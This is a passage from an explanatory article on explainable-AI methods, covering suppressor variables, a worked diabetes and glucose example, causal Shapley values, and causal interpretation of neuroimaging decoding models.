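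Whether this happens in practice is unknown, because there seems to be no published test of B-cos networks on suppressor data. Neither the study of 8×8 images nor the tests of PatternLocal included a B-cos network. A direct test would be to train B-cos networks on *XAI-TRIS* and compare their maps between independent and correlated noise.

### Causes in the world

Neither a contribution nor an association with the label shows that a feature causes anything. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their example, blood glucose is

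G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes. If the glucose reading is 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% for a patient who ate 20 units of carbohydrate, and less than 0.01% for one who ate 100. The best model gives carbohydrates a negative weight because a large breakfast already explains the high reading. Eating more would not protect anyone from diabetes.

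Glucose is informative, but it does not cause diabetes in this example either. The disease raises glucose, so skipping breakfast would lower the reading without curing the patient. A method that correctly ignored the suppressor would still highlight glucose, which is useless as a target for treatment.

Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that uses a diagram of causes and effects. When it calculates one feature's importance, it treats the others as set from outside rather than merely observed. This gives carbohydrates an importance of zero. But the user must already know the diagram, because it can't be learned from the model or, in general, from the data.

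A feature with a weight of zero can still be causally connected to the label. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) consider a stimulus that changes activity in one brain region, which then changes activity in a second. A model that predicts the stimulus from both regions does not need the second, even though the stimulus affects it, because the first already contains all the information.

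Weichwald and colleagues identify one case that supports a causal claim. If experimenters choose the stimulus at random and a region's activity differs between stimuli, the stimulus must have affected that region, directly or indirectly. This conclusion depends on the random choice of stimulus, which no contribution map can replace.
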